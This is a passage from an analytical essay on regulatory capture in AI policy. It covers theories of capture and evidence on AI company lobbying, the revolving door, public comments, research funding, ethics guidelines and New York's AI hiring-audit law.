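The firms' motive is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police should talk to the son, but the quarrel alone could not convict him. Carpenter and Moss also cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

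The history of American radio shows how easily regulatory capture can be misdiagnosed. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. According to Moss and Carpenter, a closer study found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

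The law professor James Kwak describes a more suspicious case in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over the late fees on her credit card. During the lawsuit, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Citibank then had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business because of the state's favourable rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

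Kwak, a severe critic of financial regulators, concedes that this may not have been capture. Freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper for everyone, and the regulator may have thought that this was what the statute meant. Kwak also warns that a bad outcome doesn't prove a policy was against the public interest as people could have known it at the time, even though the financial crisis of 2007–2009 made much of the earlier deregulation look reckless.

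Few cases, if any, pass such a test. The New Rambler Review calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" in its review of the book, *What Is Regulatory Capture?* Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to American air routes, comes closest, but even there they find it hard to prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. The law professor Sidney Shapiro would accept weaker evidence. At a panel discussion reported by The Regulatory Review, he argued that if an agency frequently adopts rules that favour the firms it regulates, that "raises at least an inference of capture".

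Carpenter and Moss admit that they may miss real cases, but they believe false accusations are far more common. Shapiro's standard seems right for deciding where to investigate, and Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard seems right for concluding that capture occurred. But failing to meet the stricter standard is only weak evidence that there was no capture, because an industry that exerts influence through private conversations leaves few records.

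### Weak and strong capture

Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the value of regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system.

To distinguish weak capture from strong, Moss and Carpenter start with a rule's benefits, *B*, and subtract its ordinary costs, *K*, and the loss due to capture, *C*. Capture is weak if *B − K − C* is above zero and strong if it is below zero, though they allow for a cutoff higher than zero. In the invented example, *B* is $3 billion and *K* is $1 billion. If the firms obtain exemptions that reduce the rule's value by $1.5 billion, the public still gains $500 million, and capture is weak. If they instead obtain a licensing clause that shuts out competitors and does $2.5 billion of damage, the public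 loses $500 million, and capture is strong.

The right remedy depends on whether capture is strong or weak. Stigler and many of his followers went straight from finding capture to recommending deregulation. But under weak capture, repeal would lose the $500 million that the public still gains, so it makes more sense to repair the rule. Deregulation may even be what the industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms make rules, or their enforcement, weaker than the public interest requires. They think this is now probably much more common than the older kind, in which established firms use regulation to keep out competitors. They suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from some weak capture and that strong capture is rare.

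Their scale works poorly when firms prevent a rule altogether. The outcome is then the same as having no regulation, which is the baseline for the comparison, so the $2 billion that the public has missed doesn't appear anywhere. This is a real limitation for AI policy, because a lack of regulation is among the main worries of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

### Capture without corruption

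Regulators can favour an industry without wanting anything from it. Kwak uses "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared assumptions. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social networks.

He supports this with experiments. Officers in training in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random. In another experiment, researchers chose some participants more or less at random and called them "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money. It is quite a leap from these small games to bank supervision, but Kwak also has an anecdote from 2010, when staff from the new American consumer protection bureau visited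 a large financial company. When an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors, the man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the company's regular bank regulator.

Group loyalty can also work against an industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom presumably joined to protect the environment.

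Cultural capture is hard to prove because people always have several reasons for their beliefs, and Kwak says that in most cases no one will be able to prove that it decided the outcome. Kwak (2016) conceded this point completely in a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. He still thinks ignoring the problem would be a mistake, because rules against bribery do nothing about an industry's other kinds of influence. Carpenter and Moss agree that cultural capture is important, but they still require a critic to show that firms deliberately shaped the regulators' outlook and that the public suffered.

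In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) defines "information capture" as the use of excessive information to gain control over the writing of rules. It works even on officials who are determined to resist. American agencies must consider everything people submit, and an agency that overlooks something may have to defend itself in court. Appeal courts limit the length of a brief, but agencies set no such limit on submissions. Companies therefore have good reason to send in as much technical detail as they can.

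Public interest groups run out of money or expertise before the industry does. They also depend on donors, who are less likely to pay for a dispute over technical details that are hard to explain. Once these groups drop out, the agency hears mainly from the industry, and only the industry is likely to sue. Even honest officials may then have a record of evidence that favors the industry.

Wagner adds that this can happen when no company is trying to manipulate anything. Such a case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent, even though the public loses just as much. Requiring intent is sensible for assigning blame, but a government that wants better regulation should also care about accidental capture. Under one of Wagner's proposals, which doesn't depend on motive, courts would defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part.

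### How can anyone capture a debate?

An industry has even less to fear from a rule that nobody proposes. In capture of the agenda, a question never comes up, or comes up in a form that excludes some of the answers. If no official had ever thought of the invented rule, the five firms would have saved $1 billion without a campaign, and historians would have no vote or draft to examine.

Researchers can at least check which risks get little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven leading AI developers and the papers at major AI conferences for mentions of different risks. Discrimination and false information came up often. Only 10 of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with effects on thinking and mental health, and the search found none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine. Chalkidis and Søgaard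 suggest that academic researchers follow the industry's priorities, partly because companies have more money and computing power. But they also offer more innocent explanations, so the gap alone doesn't show who caused it. For example, violent text is easier to detect than a gradual loss of skill, and researchers prefer problems on which they can make progress.

Capturing a debate goes further than capturing an agency, because it affects which questions journalists, academics and voters consider reasonable. Kwak calls influence over a whole society "deep capture", a term borrowed from the legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon. The economist Luigi Zingales has asked whether academic economists can also be captured. If the experts an agency consults have absorbed an industry's assumptions, the industry may not need to contact the agency.

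Capture of a debate is harder to prove than capture of an agency. An agency has a legal mandate, and Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can judge it by the statutes that elected politicians passed. A debate has no mandate, so one would have to judge it by some standard of good discussion, such as whether people who bear a risk can present their own evidence, and others may reject that standard. An agency also issues decisions on particular dates, so a researcher can compare its policy before and after a lobbying campaign. Opinion changes gradually, through thousands of articles and conversations, and most of the people involved sincerely believe what they say.

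The "intellectual climate" can change for many reasons, and Carpenter and Moss, applying the same test as elsewhere, count a change as capture only if it harms the public and results from firms' deliberate efforts to shape opinion for their own benefit. Some evidence could meet this standard, such as internal documents showing that a company paid for research to keep a question out of politics. Researchers could also compare what academics wrote before and after receiving company grants, or compare two similar countries, only one of which has a large AI industry. If a question came up regularly in the country without the industry and never in the other, that would at least be a clue.

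Many writers on AI use "capture" more loosely. In *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) warned that the most visible voices in industry and academia might capture AI regulation at the expense of a "silent majority" of researchers in language technology. Groups other than companies can capture a regulator, but prominence alone doesn't show that they changed policy. The AI Accountability Lab, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of what it considers patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four major AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. This is useful evidence of how companies seek influence, but proving capture would also require showing, case by case, that policy changed as a result and that the public was worse off.

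### Is AI especially prone to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high and power is concentrated in a few large companies. Like the five firms in the invented example, each of these companies has enough at stake to pay for its own lobbying. The complexity adds to the advantage developers already have from their access to the systems.

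Rapid change makes both problems worse. Goanta and colleagues describe a dilemma in which regulators hesitate at first because they know too little, and by the time they know more, the technology may have changed. Rules for AI therefore need frequent revision. A company with permanent policy staff can take part in every revision, while a charity may have the money to do so only once.

Metcalf mainly worries that safety rules will protect established companies from smaller competitors, which is close to Stigler's original concern. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, makes a similar argument with the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers because they sold illegal liquor. In R Street's version, sincere advocates of AI safety are the Baptists.

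Other critics fear that companies will keep the rules weak. Both can happen, even in the same law, but they have different effects. Capture by established firms should produce costly requirements that small developers cannot meet, while corrosive capture should produce exemptions, delays and poor enforcement. Critics need to say in advance which they expect, because if strict and weak rules both count as proof of capture, no law could count as evidence against it.

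Scholars also disagree about the remedy. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's and Olson's theories to AI and concludes that legislators should mostly rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. The risk of capture is a fair reason to be careful with new rules. But Dickinson's argument moves from capture to deregulation, a step Carpenter and Moss criticize, and its conclusion would suit any company that wanted no new rules.

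A more basic reply to the claim that AI is prone to capture is that regulators have to talk to the industry because they need knowledge that only it has. In *Corrupt or Collaborative*, the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, similarly concludes that financial regulators depend on firms for information, and that it is hard to say objectively whether a given relationship is essential or corrupting. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarize, goes further and argues that when a subject is very complex, even regulators who pursue the public interest may make decisions that seem to favour the industry. He adds that the result can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

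Meetings between officials and AI companies are very weak evidence of capture, because we would expect them under good regulation as well as bad. A better test is whether the officials could check what the companies told them. Moss and Carpenter mention American drug regulation as a field where the information that regulation produces outweighs the problems of complexity. A drug company knows its product better than anyone else, but it cannot sell a new drug until it has shown the regulator evidence that the drug is safe and works.

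## Through which channels do AI companies shape policy?

Much of the communication between companies and officials is never made public, so researchers have to ask people who see it happen. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei, a technology policy fellow at the American research institute RAND, held 17 online interviews about American policy on general-purpose AI. He and three colleagues published the results as *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at think tanks in the European Union and Britain. Wei and his colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

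Wei showed the interviewees a list of channels through which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What a company does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Promotes some problems, measures and solutions over others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies officials and takes part in hearings and consultations | 13 |
| Academia | Influences researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
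| Information management | Chooses what to release and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from officials' respect for its engineers and executives | 7 |
| Media | Influences journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations, the revolving door, shared group identity, personal networks, private auditors and standards bodies, public relations | Various | 3 to 6 each |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalls a committee or files repeated lawsuits | 1 |
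| Information overload | Sends officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Threatens officials with lawsuits or damage to their reputation | 0 |

The numbers show how many interviews a channel came up in, and a channel that everyone notices may have little effect on policy. The list probably prompted some answers. The interviewees were not a random sample, and people at think tanks and universities are well placed to see companies shaping debates and funding academics but would rarely see a threat made in private. The interviews also took place before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

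Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They disagreed about what AI regulation is for. They named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. This makes it hard for AI to meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a usable account of the public interest.

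### Setting the agenda

According to the interviewees, companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and they hold workshops on which harms deserve attention. They also publish rules for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, and several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One think tank executive thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation.

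A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds". The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. The military has more statistics and knows them better, so the critic feels they have lost the argument even if the strategy is wrong. A British policy expert said that technical discussions exclude groups that have a stake in the outcome but no engineers.

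The AI Accountability Lab found a similar pattern in the 100 news articles it studied. The corporate behaviours it recorded most often were influencing public discourse and evading existing law. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. But three-quarters of the articles came from Reuters, and journalists can report public arguments far more easily than private ones. The lab cautions that its study does not measure how much capture occurs.

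Both studies show that companies try to set the agenda. Showing that they succeed would require finding a question that officials were ready to take up and then dropped, or tracing the wording of a law back to a company's own policy. Even then, the public might not have been harmed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and a rule that a company has already tried is at least known to be workable.

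### Lobbying

Lobbying leaves better records because American companies have to disclose what they spend on it. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, the most of any large technology company. That was only slightly more than the $5.8 million it spent in the same months of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

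In percentage terms, lobbying spending has grown fastest at companies that used to lobby very little. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year before. The figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the American watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

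Figures for the first half of 2026 give a clearer picture of the individual companies. The first-quarter figures come from Fortune (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 8.0 | 7.1 | almost 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | about 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
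| Anthropic | 0.36 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

In the spring of 2026, Meta and Alphabet spent over three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, even though Anthropic's spending had more than quadrupled in a year. Alphabet paid 111 lobbyists and Meta 86. Issue One also counted 31 lobbyists at outside firms who each represented at least two of the six companies it examined.

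These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, and Axios pointed out in 2025 that the largest companies also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy, copyright and content moderation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives a narrower figure of almost $130 million, which Washington lobbyists received for work related to AI in 2025. Some AI lobbying comes from other industries. For example, Disney and the trade associations for film and recorded music lobbied on a bill that would make companies liable for unauthorized deepfakes of people's voices and likenesses.

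Even so, the AI industry and its customers have far more lobbyists than their critics do. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. They also report that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year were with the industry. Both figures suggest that officials hear from companies much more often than from anyone else.

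Companies clearly have access to politicians, but access is weak evidence of influence. One researcher told Wei that politicians more or less have to see lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Lobbying budgets are also hard to interpret, because they rise when companies feel threatened. POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, and a company might well spend more because it is losing. A small budget wouldn't be reassuring either, since a campaign can be worth far more than it costs. In the invented example of the five firms, a $10 million campaign was worth $40 million to each of them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent less than $10 million in the third quarter.

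A spending total doesn't show what a company asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards, cybersecurity and export controls among Anthropic's subjects for the second quarter. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though POGO's article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Public positions aren't a reliable guide either, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

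AI companies also influence policy through trade associations. These generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to the congressional staffer Wei interviewed. Two European interviewees thought the largest members have the most say in what the associations ask for. An official may then mistake those members' position for the view of the whole industry. One researcher considered this apparent consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

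### Changing sides

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs and was known as a critic of the technology industry. After leaving office, he took a stake in Mistral, a French AI company, and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned his case. Another mentioned a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

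The French case is more telling because O's position seems to have changed with his job and his request is on record. But it doesn't show that his former colleagues gave him anything they would have refused a stranger. The American case shows at most that Microsoft got an extra seat.

Companies also help to pay for people who stay in government. Some posts have no public funding or depend on outside money, and technology companies have helped to fund technically trained staff for Congress. The former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are somewhat less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the experts bring the industry's outlook with them, or because they can recognize a bad draft. Comparing them with equally qualified staff on public salaries could help show which explanation is right.

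The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door matters. Two thought it was not yet a major problem. Others expected it to become one as soon as there were rules, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written them. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry and likely to stay that way.

The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, wants the next Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI companies out of high-level posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. That would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but a government without anyone who has worked on large models would depend even more on what companies chose to tell it. The case for a ban would be much stronger with evidence that officials who later joined AI companies had treated those companies more leniently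 than their colleagues had. The examples here are individual careers, so they can't establish whether that is true.

### What companies put on the record

If Wagner's theory of information capture is right, we would expect industry to crowd the public record with technical evidence. American agencies have to invite comments from anyone on most proposed rules, and they also do so when they are only gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to examine who gives regulators evidence about AI.

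The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and selected 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. All were strongly related to AI and had led to some response from the government, such as guidance or a report. These 40 documents drew 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and removed form letters and other duplicates, leaving 2,664.

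A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the sources cited in each comment. In 101 comments that the researchers had annotated by hand, it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the citations, depending on their form. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They compared types of commenter using statistical models that controlled for comment length and the habits of particular organizations.

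Comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as comments of the same length from businesses. The ratio was 2.3 for civil society groups, 2.2 for government bodies and 1.7 for trade associations and coalitions. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms argue informally and their associations address the regulator in legal terms.

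The researchers conclude that the data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This counts against a crude version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm everyone else with studies. It also fits the interviews, where only one person mentioned information overload. But Wagner was concerned about volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes differences in volume. The researchers also excluded documents attached to the comments, where an industry's longest technical material is likely to be. And a company can describe its own tests or engineering experience at length without citing anyone.

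Tran and colleagues also looked for organizations that cite their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis did so at least once, but just 38 of them made about 55 per cent of all such citations. The 38 consisted of 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The researchers therefore suspect that the risk of capture through comments comes from a few organizations that keep submitting their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole.

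"Reflexivity without reflection" also states at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often, but its figures contradict this. About 16 per cent of the research works that businesses cited were their own, against 40 per cent for universities. About 64 per cent of businesses' citations of their own research were to preprints, which have not yet gone through peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities. That isn't very suspicious, since preprints made up 42 per cent of all the research cited in the field.

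Agencies must consider comments but don't have to agree with them. Many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not measure what effect the evidence had. The research they summarize from other fields is divided. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. More recent studies that compare large numbers of comments by computer have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain.

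Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. If so, a company may have lost on a rule that discusses its objections for several pages, and measuring influence by counting such mentions would count that loss as influence.

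Comments also contain only what people choose to submit. In nine of the interviews, Wei heard complaints about how AI companies control information. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers still published such details. Companies say little about their training data, and some have claimed not to know how their data suppliers treat workers. Officials can't consider information they never receive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have changed the officials' decisions.

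### The press

Officials and voters also learn about AI from the news. The AI Accountability Lab cites an analysis of 1,000 articles in which journalists quoted company representatives by far the most, and none of the 25 most-quoted people came from civil society. In another study it cites, 67 per cent of quotations in *New York Times* coverage came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. Companies also pay for sponsored articles and host events with news organizations. One interviewee told Wei that a trade association had spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI.

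People at AI companies are bound to appear in stories about what those companies have done, and a journalist can quote them in order to criticize what they said. Both interviewees with experience in Congress said the press can also be "super anti-tech". The interviewees who mentioned public relations campaigns could not say how well the campaigns worked. Polls taken before and after a campaign, in places that saw the advertisements and places that did not, would at least show whether opinion changed.

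### Paying for research

Wei's interviewees discussed academics more than any other intermediary. Complaints about the industry's influence on academics were already familiar. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that funding helps a company look responsible, influence what universities decide and what scientists study, and find academics who may be useful to it. Meredith Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture*, from the same year, compared the industry's dominance of AI research to the American military's dominance of science during the Cold War. Because companies also control the software and computing power, Whittaker wrote, "they make the water in which AI research swims", a line the AI Accountability Lab quotes.

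The Lab's own review (2026) describes a similar situation, in which some scholars draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Companies also pay for doctoral programmes and joint research grants, and sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency). One AI ethics researcher told Wei about a group of people at FAccT who were very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever had ties to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, a large share of them had.

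The anecdote can support either side. Evidently, ties to companies are common but had not stopped these people from criticizing companies. The Lab's paper, which calls corporate capture an emergency, appeared at FAccT in 2026, and Wei's study appeared at another conference on the Lab's list of sponsored events, so any sponsors who wanted to keep such work out did not succeed.

Arguably, company funding need not bias findings. Companies often want to know whether their products work, and a grant may pay for careful research that no public body would have funded. Wei and colleagues concede that companies can support people who already agree with them without paying anyone to change their mind or compromising the independence of the research.

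Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, accept nearly all of that but still see a problem, which they call "industrial selection". Suppose 20 research groups study why false stories spread online. Ten examine user behaviour and ten examine product design, and each group publishes two papers a year. A company then funds only the ten that study users, and the extra staff allow each of them to publish six. The share of papers about users rises from half to three-quarters. No one has altered a result or even a research plan, but an official who reads the literature will conclude that users are the main problem.

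According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies have promoted a shift in attention away from their products. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage users from sharing bad content. Soft drink makers similarly paid for studies of exercise and obesity. Such research can have this effect even when it is sound and useful.

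Several comparisons in other industries have found a link between funding and results. Studies funded by drug and medical device makers report greater effectiveness than other studies. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to connect second-hand smoke with lung cancer, and reviewers with soft drink funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. These comparisons don't show whether the money influenced the researchers or went to those who already held views that suited the funder. They also come from medicine and public health. It is reasonable to guess that AI research works the same way, but this needs to be tested separately.

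The technology cases that Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss are mostly about social media, and some can be read in more than one way. When Meta's researchers studied whether the platform raised well-being, they accepted results with up to a one in ten chance of arising by luck. A collaboration on the 2020 American election was much stricter. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. That result would have passed the usual threshold of one in twenty, but it failed after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Under the looser standard, Meta would have had to report that it influenced an election. However, such a correction is good practice in a study with many outcomes, so the fault may lie with the well-being research.

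Unpublished research is a more serious worry, because no outsider can check it. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality products. They also said that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that it would have deleted material only to protect minors' privacy. The effect on policy is easier to imagine here than with a grant or a sponsored conference, because legislators learned of the research from the employees and not from the company.

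Comparing academics' work before and after a company grant would show whether their views changed, but it would miss industrial selection, which in the example occurred without any of the 20 groups changing its views. To test better for bias in AI research, a company could let a public body distribute some of its grants by lottery among all qualified applicants. Researchers could then compare the resulting papers with those funded by grants whose recipients the company chose.

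If the literature turns out to favour the industry, that bias may reach regulators mainly through universities, government bodies and civil society groups rather than companies. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, these groups cited research far more often than businesses did. They are also the commenters who seem most independent, and most of them would not know that they were passing on a bias.

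## Does a focus on safety and bias leave out other questions, and who benefits?

Instrumental framing means treating a technology's aims as given and asking only how to reach them with fewer faults. The panel in the invented city did this when it made the fraud score fairer while families went on waiting. Critics say real AI policy has the same fault on a much larger scale. Officials and researchers discuss bias and safety at length, but give little time to whether anyone should build a system at all, who should own it, what it does to workers, how much energy it uses and how much power it gives to a few companies.

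This complaint combines three claims: that the framing is narrow, that the AI industry made it narrow, and that the industry gains from it. Each needs its own evidence. We can show that a framing is narrow by reading guidelines and laws, but to find the cause, we need to know who wrote them and why. A company can also profit from a framing it did nothing to create.

### Ethics guidelines

Much of the early response to biased software consisted of ethical principles. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles. The number published each year rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. The principles mostly dealt with fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency.

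Ethics washing is the use of ethics principles, boards or research to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Green thinks the principles make this easy, because they are vague and nobody enforces them. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (Van Maanen, 2022) describes the related practice of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles restrict it least. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls objected that having too many lists of principles encouraged such shopping, so they combined six of the lists into a new one.

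Some evidence suggests that guidelines change little. Van Maanen cites a controlled study in which an ethics code had no effect on software engineers' behaviour. Principles do seem to work in medicine. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, follows the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt in attributing this to doctors' shared aims and the strict regulation around them. AI developers have no common profession, and their principles had much less legal backing when they wrote them.

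The researcher Rodrigo Ochigame argues that companies promoted ethics in order to escape regulation, which none of the evidence above shows. In his account, as scandals and talk of regulation grew in 2018, companies moved the discussion towards voluntary principles and technical adjustments. For example, they would encourage the police to adopt "unbiased" facial recognition, which left aside whether the police should use facial recognition at all.

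Prietl (2021), in *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind* ("Why ethics standards are not everything"), shares the suspicion of ethics washing, but her argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She examined what 16 initiatives left unsaid, drawing them from an inventory kept by the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, which listed 160 by the summer of 2020. She chose them to differ in who had published them, how widely they applied and how binding they were.

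Prietl found that the guidelines address individual decision-makers and contain little about the social conditions in which those people act. They treat harm as isolated faults that experts can correct by building better technology. They do not include political debate about which technologies are desirable, and for what, among the options. The guidelines seldom discuss inequality, and when they do, they usually reduce it to fairness, meaning equal treatment.

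Prietl's example of the last problem is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers have worked on making it equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Even if they succeed, she expects it to keep rating Black defendants as high-risk more often, because it relies on factors such as unemployment and poor education, which racism has made more common among Black people. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and gave the groups different access to support. Mothers and older people had found it harder to get jobs in the past, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Whether people with poor prospects should get less help was a decision about welfare spending, which better training data wouldn't settle.

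Prietl makes a good case that the guidelines are narrow, although she doesn't report how many of the 16 share each limitation. Her sample makes it harder to blame industry alone, because it included documents from governments, universities and civil society as well as companies. She traces the guidelines' shared assumptions to the individualism of Western moral philosophy. Alpsancar reports a similar finding by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, who read several well-known statements, including the Montreal Declaration. The statements presented AI as inevitable, so society could only choose between letting it spread unregulated and taming it.

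However, guidelines on how to build AI wouldn't normally cover whether to build it. Fire codes don't cover whether a town needs another hotel, which is fine because a planning committee decides that. Narrow guidelines are a problem only if no other body considers the wider question.

### New York's bias audits

New York City went beyond voluntary principles. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official summary from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

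*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that an independent auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not require an employer with a poor ratio to do anything further.

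This is a clear case of instrumental framing. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 and pass the audit, although it would be useless to the employer and insulting to the applicants. The audit doesn't have to establish whether the tool can recognize a good worker or whether the employer needs one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

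Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, which turned up 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rest had broken the law, because an employer that has no tool, or considers its tool exempt, doesn't have to publish anything.

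In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI (Comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Applicants often didn't know that a machine had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. The city has promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

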